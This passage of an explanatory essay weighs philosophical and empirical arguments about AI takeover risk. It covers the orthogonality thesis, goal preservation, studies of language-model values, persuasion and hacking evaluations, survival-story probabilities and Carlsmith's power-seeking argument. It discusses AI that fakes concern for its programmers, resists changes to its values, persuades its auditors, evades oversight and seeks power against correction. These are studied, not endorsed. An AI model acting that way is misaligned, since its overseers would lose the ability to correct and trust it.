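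The obvious remedy is to use the same sense in both premises, and Müller and Cannon try this in each direction.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because a superintelligence should be able to examine and change its goals, as people can. A person raised to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see that as a waste of a life.

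If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes doubtful, because a program can far surpass people at chess or Go without being dangerous outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

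A problem-solver's "frame" is what it treats as relevant. A chess program could threaten people only if it could widen its frame, for example by working out that more electricity would improve its play. But a program that can do this has begun to resemble a general intelligence, and Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also consider whether winning at chess matters.

They imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who warn about AI suppose that such a system could arrive at thoughts like these:

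- It could win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery.
- It cannot win if someone turns it off.
- Killing all humans would improve its chances of winning.

Other thoughts are supposedly out of its reach:

- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Stabbing the opponent would hurt her, which is a reason not to do it.
- Some things are more important than winning at Go.

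The line between the lists looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon. They conclude that no notion of intelligence is both general enough to make the system a threat to humanity and instrumental enough to rule out ethical reflection.

Müller and Cannon also consider two ways of repairing the argument. One is relativism. If no goal is better than any other, reflecting on goals cannot reveal a better one, and the orthogonality thesis could hold even for general intelligence. But people who warn of extinction would then have to accept that it is bad only by their own standards. They complain that nobody has stated this relativist assumption openly or defended it.

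The other repair is to suppose that the system sees that its goal is wrong but isn't moved to change it. Müller and Cannon question whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible. They also ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all would be dangerous. They think anyone who makes this repair no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

This treatment of the second repair is the weakest part of their case. A paperclip maximiser has plenty of motivation, but none of it is moral. The repair also doesn't replace the orthogonality thesis, because a gap between moral insight and motivation is much of what the thesis's defenders have in mind. Dung answers them in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* by pointing out that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral understanding. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world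 and not care about acting on them.

### Why an agent might keep a worthless goal

The fullest reply comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which a superintelligent agent might fail to act on moral reflection, and he takes them one at a time:

- *The agent is unable to reflect on its goals.* Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence by definition has the intellectual abilities that people have.
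- *It is able to reflect but doesn't.* He leaves this open. People seem to reflect on their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would reflect even more, but the answer could depend on how engineers design it.
- *It reflects but never revises its goals.* He largely accepts this.
- *It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones.* He rejects this too, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve.

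His case for the third possibility is the goal-preservation argument. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It has not switched yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. In most situations, keeping the paperclip goal will lead to more, so the system keeps it.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system could not move beyond its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a system that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do.

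This answer protects the thesis, but it also lets a defender dismiss any change of goals a critic describes by saying that the system's true goal was different all along. The argument does show that an agent with a fixed standard would have no reason of its own to abandon it. Whether training will produce agents with fixed standards is a separate question that can't be settled by defining "final goal".

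Häggström also denies that there are two kinds of intelligence to confuse. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he counts all intelligence as instrumental. On AlphaGo+++, he says that "accessible" is ambiguous, since it can mean that the system can consider a thought or that it can come to believe it. A superintelligence could consider everything on both lists. Whether it could come to believe them all depends on whether they are true, because greater intelligence makes false beliefs harder to hold. For example, nobody expects a superintelligence to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. And if "better" means only "more games won" to the system, then in that sense it is false that keeping promises is better, other things being equal.

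Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals. Häggström's explanation is that people are confused about what their final goals are and try out one after another. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. Alternatively, humans and AI systems may differ in this respect. None of these explanations has much evidence. A person who leaves a well-paid career after thinking about the harm it does looks like a real case of reflection changing a goal.

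The argument can avoid the equivocation if "intelligence" means general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on goals, in both premises. The orthogonality thesis can still be true in this sense, provided that an agent can follow every moral argument and remain unmoved. The dispute is then about whether moral understanding can motivate an agent that had no prior wish to be good, which is a question for moral philosophy and psychology.

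### Moral truth, bargaining and other reasons to change a goal

Häggström concedes that his case would fail if three disputed views were all true. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order:

- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism, in the form needed here: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Moral internalism, again in a strong form: any such agent that knows them will act on them.

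If all three hold, a paperclip maximiser would give up its goal of making paperclips once it became intelligent enough. Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors is then somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible. He doubts the Tall Order but assigns it some probability, so the chance of catastrophe is correspondingly lower, though not zero.

Philosophers are divided on these views. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent did the same for internalism. If the two answers were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both views. He thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would lower that share.

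He also argues that internalism would offer little protection. Its weaker forms hold that moral judgements motivate only agents who are, say, psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might not be. Even the strong form is only a view about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists can accept that some people may argue expertly about ethics without being at all inclined to act on it, but they deny that these people sincerely judge that they ought to act. Similarly, a superintelligence might declare that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalism would imply only that its declaration was not a sincere moral judgement. On Dung's account, the system lacks motivation, and more intelligence would not supply it.

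Even a moral superintelligence might not be safe for people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible. The system would then have reason to replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise: keep the Milky Way for people and use the rest of the accessible universe to maximize pleasure. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't endorse it.

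Stuart Armstrong, whom Häggström thanks for the idea, pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere under the orthogonality thesis, but it ends in one place under the Tall Order. An intermediate possibility is that there are a moderate number of end points. Designers then could not give a system any goal they liked, but they could try to start it on a path that leads to a good one.

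A system might also change its final goal for reasons unrelated to moral truth. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that promises to reward a woman, Alice, if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. If the AI could visibly rewrite its goals so that breaking a promise counted as a heavy loss, Alice would trust it, and it would do better by the standard of its original goals. Such a change makes sense only if other agents can at least partly observe it and will treat the AI differently as a result.

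The later reply to Müller and Cannon gives a cruder example. A more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the more powerful AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser agrees because that means more paperclips.

Miller and colleagues treat cases like these as counterexamples to a strong orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. The cases don't refute a weak version, on which almost every pairing is possible in some environment. The weak version covers the most worrying environment, where one AI is by far the most powerful agent, doesn't need anyone's trust and can keep the goal it started with. Miller and colleagues expect the goals of many AIs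 in fierce competition to converge on whatever helps an AI survive, which need not be good for anyone else. An AI that still depends on its programmers would have a reason to acquire real concern for them, but faking that concern would serve it even better if it could avoid being caught.

### A weaker premise about goals

A warning about AI doesn't need a premise as strong as the orthogonality thesis. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) draws a more modest lesson, that beneficial goals won't emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. With this in place of the thesis, the argument becomes:

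1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. High ability does not reliably bring benign goals.
3. So there is a risk that an AI with harmful goals will be out of human control.

This version assumes general intelligence throughout. Even if Müller and Cannon are right that such a system might revise its goals, it could also fail to, or revise them for the worse. Premise 2 is only that improvement is not reliable. Müller and Cannon's evidence from human beings fits this premise well, since people can all reflect on their aims, yet some very intelligent people have pursued terrible ones.

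An argument that uses the weaker premise depends on how minds and machines actually develop, so evidence can count against it. Dung discusses a proposal by the philosopher Peter Railton that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, systems that become highly capable will acquire moral abilities by default, even though an amoral superintelligence remains possible. This would be a more serious problem for the weaker premise than for Bostrom's thesis. The reply is again that moral ability is different from moral motivation, but the reply is less secure here because the two might usually develop together.

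*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the broader claim that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values. In organisms, perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with needs, so what a creature learns depends on what it requires to survive and flourish. If this also holds for machines, their intelligence is tied to some values, but not necessarily benign ones, since a machine whose intelligence was tied to its own survival could still be dangerous.

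The best evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Dung points out that engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they specify. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles indefinitely, which shows great skill at pursuing a pointless goal. He leaves open whether broad competence in the real world is also compatible with almost any goal. Perhaps a system can acquire such competence only through certain kinds of reward, which would limit its possible goals.

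At the end of their paper, Müller and Cannon grant that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They deny only that this would involve general superintelligence or a singularity. For loss of control, that distinction matters less than whether people could stop the system in time.

### Whether the values of language models improve with capability

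If high ability reliably brought benign goals, more capable language models should have better values. Researchers have recently begun to measure whether they do. Their results bear more on the weaker premise than on the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is only about what is possible and is compatible with almost any pattern among existing models.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then checked whether each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking. More capable models, as measured by a test of general knowledge, were more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The preferences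 of different models also became more alike as capability rose. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this happened because the models learned from overlapping data, in which case it would not show that intelligence shapes values.

The models' preferences improved with capability in some respects but not in others. More capable models were generally more averse to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. They were also more averse to future changes in their own values. This resembles goal preservation, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that it does not show models actively resisting such changes. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

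These findings matter less if the models have no stable values to begin with. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a more demanding test. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences met this standard on average. The results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show no steady gain from scale:

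| Model, smallest to largest | Coherent sequences, reasoning off | Coherent sequences, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering improved coherence at every size, but the middle-sized model was the most coherent with or without reasoning. The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole sequence, and most models' choices did broadly follow the intended order. The test can also be too lenient, because a flat sequence passes and a model can score well by ignoring the improvements. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent with reasoning on, but Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. The study weakens the claim that coherent values emerge with scale, but does not show that the models have no values.

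Coherence matters here because the goal-preservation argument describes an agent that judges everything by one settled standard. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in the way such an agent would. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

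A model's error can be split into bias, the consistent part, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance, the inconsistent part, as when its wrong answers are scattered. The model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. If an agent competently pursued the wrong goal, its error would be mostly bias.

Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

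That would count against the paperclip story, but incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance. Incoherence has doubled from 25 to 50 per cent, although the large model has less bias and less variance. The experiment also measured how models fall short of known targets set by someone else. A system with a goal of its own might pursue it more consistently than it answers exam questions.

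One study did find steady movement towards human values. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas about self-driving cars, in which the car must harm one group or another. He varied nine factors, including the age, number and social status of those at risk, and compared the models' choices with those of people in an online experiment that had collected 40 million decisions. The distance $D$ between a model's pattern of choices and the human pattern shrank with the number of parameters $S$, the adjustable values in the model:

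$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times larger is about 21 per cent closer to the human pattern, and halving the distance takes a thousandfold increase in size. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. This is some evidence that larger models judge more as people do. But people's average choices, which may depend on a victim's social status, are not a standard of goodness. The test also measured judgements about hypothetical crashes, and a system could have that kind of moral understanding without caring about morality.

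All these studies are also limited because most of the models had been trained to be helpful and harmless, so a link between size and values could reflect that training as much as any effect of intelligence. Values do seem to respond to training. Mazeika and colleagues altered a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations outside the training examples. If goals and ability can vary independently, developers have to choose good goals and ensure that models keep them, but they also have some prospect of succeeding.

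## The argument that greater intelligence brings control

A machine with harmful goals threatens people only if it can get its way. Many writers infer that it could simply because it would be more intelligent than people are. Russell's version, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, compares people with gorillas. The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. Russell calls this the gorilla problem: can people keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines? Written out as an argument, the comparison runs:

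1. People decide what happens to gorillas because people are more intelligent.
2. Machines could become more intelligent than people.
3. So machines could come to decide what happens to people.

Premise 1 is only partly true if intelligence means what a single mind can do. A hundred thousand years ago people had brains about as large as ours, and gorillas as a species had little to fear from them. Since then people have gained knowledge, tools and ways for large numbers of strangers to work together. Intelligence probably made these gains possible, but it took a very long time to lead to control. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise about how machines would make similar gains. The comparison is also uneven because gorillas had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people choose how to train machines and what to connect them to. Russell himself relies on this difference when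 he proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want and so defer to them.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom made the missing premise more specific by listing six strategic skills an AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. A system that excelled at the first could use it to acquire the others. The list makes the inference from intelligence to control easier to test, since researchers can measure persuasion or hacking without settling what intelligence is.

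### Intelligence as prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute connect intelligence and control more closely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they describe intelligence as prediction, which is working out what will happen, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. In their account, a superintelligence is much better than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem, at least where human performance can be improved on. They expect such a system to win any conflict with humanity, much as a spectator who doesn't know how a top chess program will win can still be sure that it will.

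This definition seems to make the inference true by stipulation. If steering means bringing about the outcomes one chooses, then anything that steers much better than people will get its way when its aims conflict with theirs. Nobody could object that a superintelligence might fail to gain control, because a system that failed would not count as one. The argument would then depend entirely on the claim that companies can build such a system, which a sceptic about control could doubt.

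The definition implies less about control if steering is only skill at choosing actions. A brilliant strategist in a locked cell may have no action that leads to freedom. The chess comparison leaves out this problem because both players start with equal forces. A program that started with only its king could not win, however well it played. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the machine with any one human, while a machine seeking control would face governments, companies and armies, which can do things that no individual can. On this reading, their conclusion needs premises about the machine's access and resources, and about how far it could outdo people at the tasks that matter for power. Some of those tasks might be less like chess than like noughts and crosses, where no one can improve on perfect play.

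### Intelligence, capability and power

Critics often object that intelligence is not power. Physicists don't rule the world, and heads of government seldom have the highest test scores in their countries. Defenders of the argument reply that differences in intelligence among people are small compared with the gap between people and gorillas, so human politics may be no guide to the effects of a much larger gap.

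Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a better version of this complaint in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and that people owe theirs to technology. Modern people hardly differ biologically from ancient ones, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Stated without the word "intelligence", the worry is that AI will grow more capable, that capability will bring power, and that power will lead to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will keep growing, but they want to prevent this from giving AI power by limiting what systems can access, monitoring them and keeping people in charge of important decisions.

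They also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. This is a good answer to the gorilla comparison, since gorillas have no humans helping them. But it depends on people being able to trust the AI that helps them. If that AI shares the faults of the system it is supposed to check, people may be no better off.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly, in three stages. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. An invention may therefore have little influence for years. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but disputes that AI therefore resembles past technologies.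 It rejects the view that AI is merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

Another argument is that the world itself limits what any reasoner can achieve. Some events are close to unpredictable. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Better reasoning from the same measurements might not extend it at all. Experiments also take time, and a drug trial that measures survival after five years lasts at least five years. Human institutions add delays, such as votes, court cases and payments that need two signatures. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already near the limit in some areas that feature in warnings about AI. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained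 people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

Chaos and delay limit what a system can do, but a system competing with people only has to forecast better than they do, not perfectly. These limits therefore protect people only where human forecasts are already close to the best possible, so the specific predictions involved matter more than the general point about chaos or delay.

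### Speed, copies and coordination

A system might also gain power without reasoning more deeply than people. Bostrom's book describes a mind that thinks like a human but enormously faster. Even at 50 times human speed, a system could do a year's thinking in about a week. It would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish, but it could plan the next one and analyse every result long before a human team could. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people are slow, but they think that speed is irrelevant to most real tasks and that people can use narrow automated tools for the few exceptions.

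AIs could also gain control through their numbers, without any one of them being cleverer than a person. Bales and colleagues pointed out that capable systems could become very numerous because software is easy to copy. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, develop this idea into a scenario where millions of human-level AIs are in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems.

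Copies of one model might also coordinate better than people do. Many institutions are safe because a conspiracy would need many people, any of whom might refuse or talk. A rule that two officials must approve a payment relies on the officials judging independently. If both are copies of the same model, the same mistake or bad aim could get past both. People came to dominate gorillas partly through numbers and cooperation, so many coordinating copies are a closer parallel than the single superior intellect usually imagined.

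None of these routes requires a single scale of intelligence or a humanlike mind. They require people to run the copies and give them access, so Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people should refuse. A system running at 50 times human speed also gains little if it must wait for a person to approve each important action. How much speed and the number of copies help depends on the task, and two of the skills on Bostrom's list have now been measured.

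### Evidence on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a language model about a non-political topic.

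The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and elite debaters. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

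| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first experiment, AI shifted opinion by about 13 points, while the best individual human shifted it by an estimated 9.9. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

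The AI probably outperformed the debaters because it wrote more, and faster. Their replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So speed matters in at least one activity that Bostrom counted as strategic, and an AI no more skilled than a champion debater can still beat one. Unlike the debater, it could also hold many conversations at once.

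Opinions about policy are easy to change, and the participants had agreed to a written conversation. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Donating costs money, but many people are glad to give to a children's charity. Neither result refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but they do show that persuasion in this kind of conversation can go well beyond what even elite persuaders achieve. That might be enough for a misaligned system, which Hackenburg and colleagues warn could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

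### Evidence on hacking

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested how well AI models can hack a simulated company network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports how many steps of a 32-step intrusion each model completed on its own. With the same computing budget, the average rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A tenfold larger budget improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the best run reached step 22. In April the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

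The budget result resembles the one on persuasion, because the same model got further just by working for longer. But the simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows that models can carry out a long intrusion against weak defences, but not how they would fare against an alert security team that had AI of its own.

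### An argument from "extremely powerful" AI

Cappelen and colleagues, who are philosophers, analyse an argument whose two premises don't mention intelligence. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues claim only that the chance of destruction is significant, not that both premises are true. "Extremely powerful" means having whatever capabilities it takes to threaten humanity's survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The argument covers a period of a few thousand years.

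Cappelen and colleagues then ask how humanity could survive, and find four main ways. They call these survival stories, and raise difficulties for each:

- *Technical plateau.* Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. The difficulty is that AI keeps improving with investment, and that large numbers of human-level systems might be powerful enough.
- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research. To do so, governments would have to agree on the danger, give up the benefits and trust their rivals to stop too.
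- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful systems exist, but destroying people doesn't serve their goals. Indifference would be enough, provided the systems did not compete with people for resources or resist human control. But developers would have little reason to stop at indifferent systems, since they want AI that does useful work.
- *Oversight.* Some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. Every safeguard has weak points, such as a tired supervisor or a faulty off switch, and over thousands of years small risks add up.

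The last difficulty depends heavily on the length of time considered. If oversight had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over 1,000.

Humanity needs only one of the four stories to come true, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail:

$$P(\text{destruction}) = (1-t)(1-c)(1-a)(1-o)$$

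Here $t$ is the probability of a technical plateau, and $c$, $a$ and $o$ are the probabilities of a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, each on the assumption that the stories before it have failed. Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
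| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, the chances of failure are 90, 80, 50 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a 21.6 per cent chance of destruction. Moderate differences about each story therefore produce large differences in the result. Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless think that the difficulties rule out the strong optimist's numbers, and that the chance of destruction is at least 5 per cent. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance must give alignment or oversight more than a 75 per cent chance to get below 5 per cent.

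The same calculation shows how much a dispute about intelligence can change the estimated risk. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the objection that intelligence has no single scale only under the technical plateau, where it might suggest that superintelligence is impossible. If the objection persuades the alignment fan to raise the chance of a technical plateau from 10 to 50 per cent, the chance of destruction falls from 21.6 to 12 per cent. That is a large change, but the remaining risk is still serious. The increase to 50 per cent is also generous, because the objection does not rule out danger from the speed or number of AI systems.

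The calculation is also about survival rather than control. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately exclude what they call mere loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. A future in which machines run the world's governments and people flourish under them would therefore count as survival, although it would also be a takeover. The chance of losing control could be high even if the chance of destruction on these figures is low.

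### What the commentaries dispute

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published four commentaries on the paper, with replies. One of them, *Automation and Its Discontents* by Sterri and Skjelbred, disputes Cappelen and colleagues' suggestion that AI accidents could be used to win support for the ban. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that companies will call a small accident a fixable glitch, that a huge one may come too late, and that dangerous systems may behave well until they are powerful enough that they no longer need to. They would rather use workers' anger at rapid automation. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good case in which labour unrest led to a permanent ban, though New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol, which is still in force, may be an exception.

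The other three commentaries address the link between ability and control more directly. Dung describes futures with many superhuman systems, perhaps all of them misaligned and beyond human oversight, in which none can seize power because the others would stop it. A system could be far more intelligent than any person without controlling anyone. People might have little influence over what the machines did collectively, but they could survive. Since the four stories don't clearly cover such futures, Dung thinks the calculation gives an upper bound on the risk. He would combine it with arguments that start from particular routes to disaster, which give a lower bound because they also leave some routes out. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They add that rival machines might fight rather than bargain, and that well-behaved ones might be weaker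 than the rest.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that a technical plateau would make people safe. Some dangers are decisive, like a nuclear war that a few people could start. Others accumulate, as in a financial crisis, where connected institutions lose resilience over years until a shock brings them down. AI of modest ability, used everywhere, might weaken society this way. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if relatively weak systems led to extinction over hundreds of years, they would count as powerful enough, so there would have been no technical plateau. This saves the argument, but "extremely powerful" now covers any AI whose effects could eventually be fatal, even if no system could overpower anyone. As with the definition by steering, stretching the phrase by stipulation makes it less useful for identifying which systems to worry about.

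In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) disputes the inference from conflict to destruction. Nation states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict, yet nobody concludes from this alone that they will destroy humanity. Svarc argues that anyone who predicts this should describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of those in charge of them. Svarc adds that even a system with some reason to want power need not want it regardless of the consequences. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but this doesn't mean he always has reason to seek more.

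Cappelen and colleagues reply that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only between parties of roughly comparable power. People may be unable to deter machines that are vastly more powerful. This is the gorilla comparison with power in place of intelligence, and it is more convincing in that form because gorillas plainly can't deter people. But the argument applies only once the gap in power is already very large. While AI systems still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, people can do them serious harm, and deterrence or plain refusal might work.

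## The argument that systems which plan will seek power

An AI system strong enough to take control from people might never try to, but if it can plan, there is a reason to expect that it would. A system that pursues objectives can often pursue them better with more money, more computing power or less interference, so it may seek these things whatever its objectives are. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) builds a full argument for the risk of AI takeover on this idea. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, uses "intelligence" only as a label for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He adds that very little will rest on the term, and that readers who dislike it can substitute the list of abilities.

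### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
- *Agentic planning.* It makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
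- *Strategic awareness.* Its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His premises are that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
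4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, say over a trillion dollars' worth of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Premises 1 to 5 amount to a takeover, while premise 6 is a judgement about how bad it would be.

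Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these together. In 2021 this gave him about 5 per cent overall, which he raised to more than 10 per cent a year later. He put premise 1 at about 65 per cent, so his original total implies about 8 per cent for the other five premises together. Most of his doubt was about what people would do with such systems and how the systems would behave, and much less of it was about whether machines could become so capable.

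He lists several reasons to doubt premise 2. Translating a text or classifying a protein seems to need no planning or awareness of power, and specialised systems may need less of both. His case for the premise, as Bales and colleagues summarise it, is that systems that pursue goals are well suited to complex real-world tasks, and that training for such tasks might produce goal pursuit even if no engineer intended it. Bales and colleagues also cite Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. Companies have since worked hard on agents that carry out long tasks on their own, which suggests that there are real incentives to build planners. However, an agent can plan a large coding job and carry it out without much awareness of power.

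Power-seeking matters especially to the argument because it would set the system against the people trying to correct it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist being cleaned up. A system that does not seek power can still do harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power when people intervene.

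### What the argument still assumes about minds

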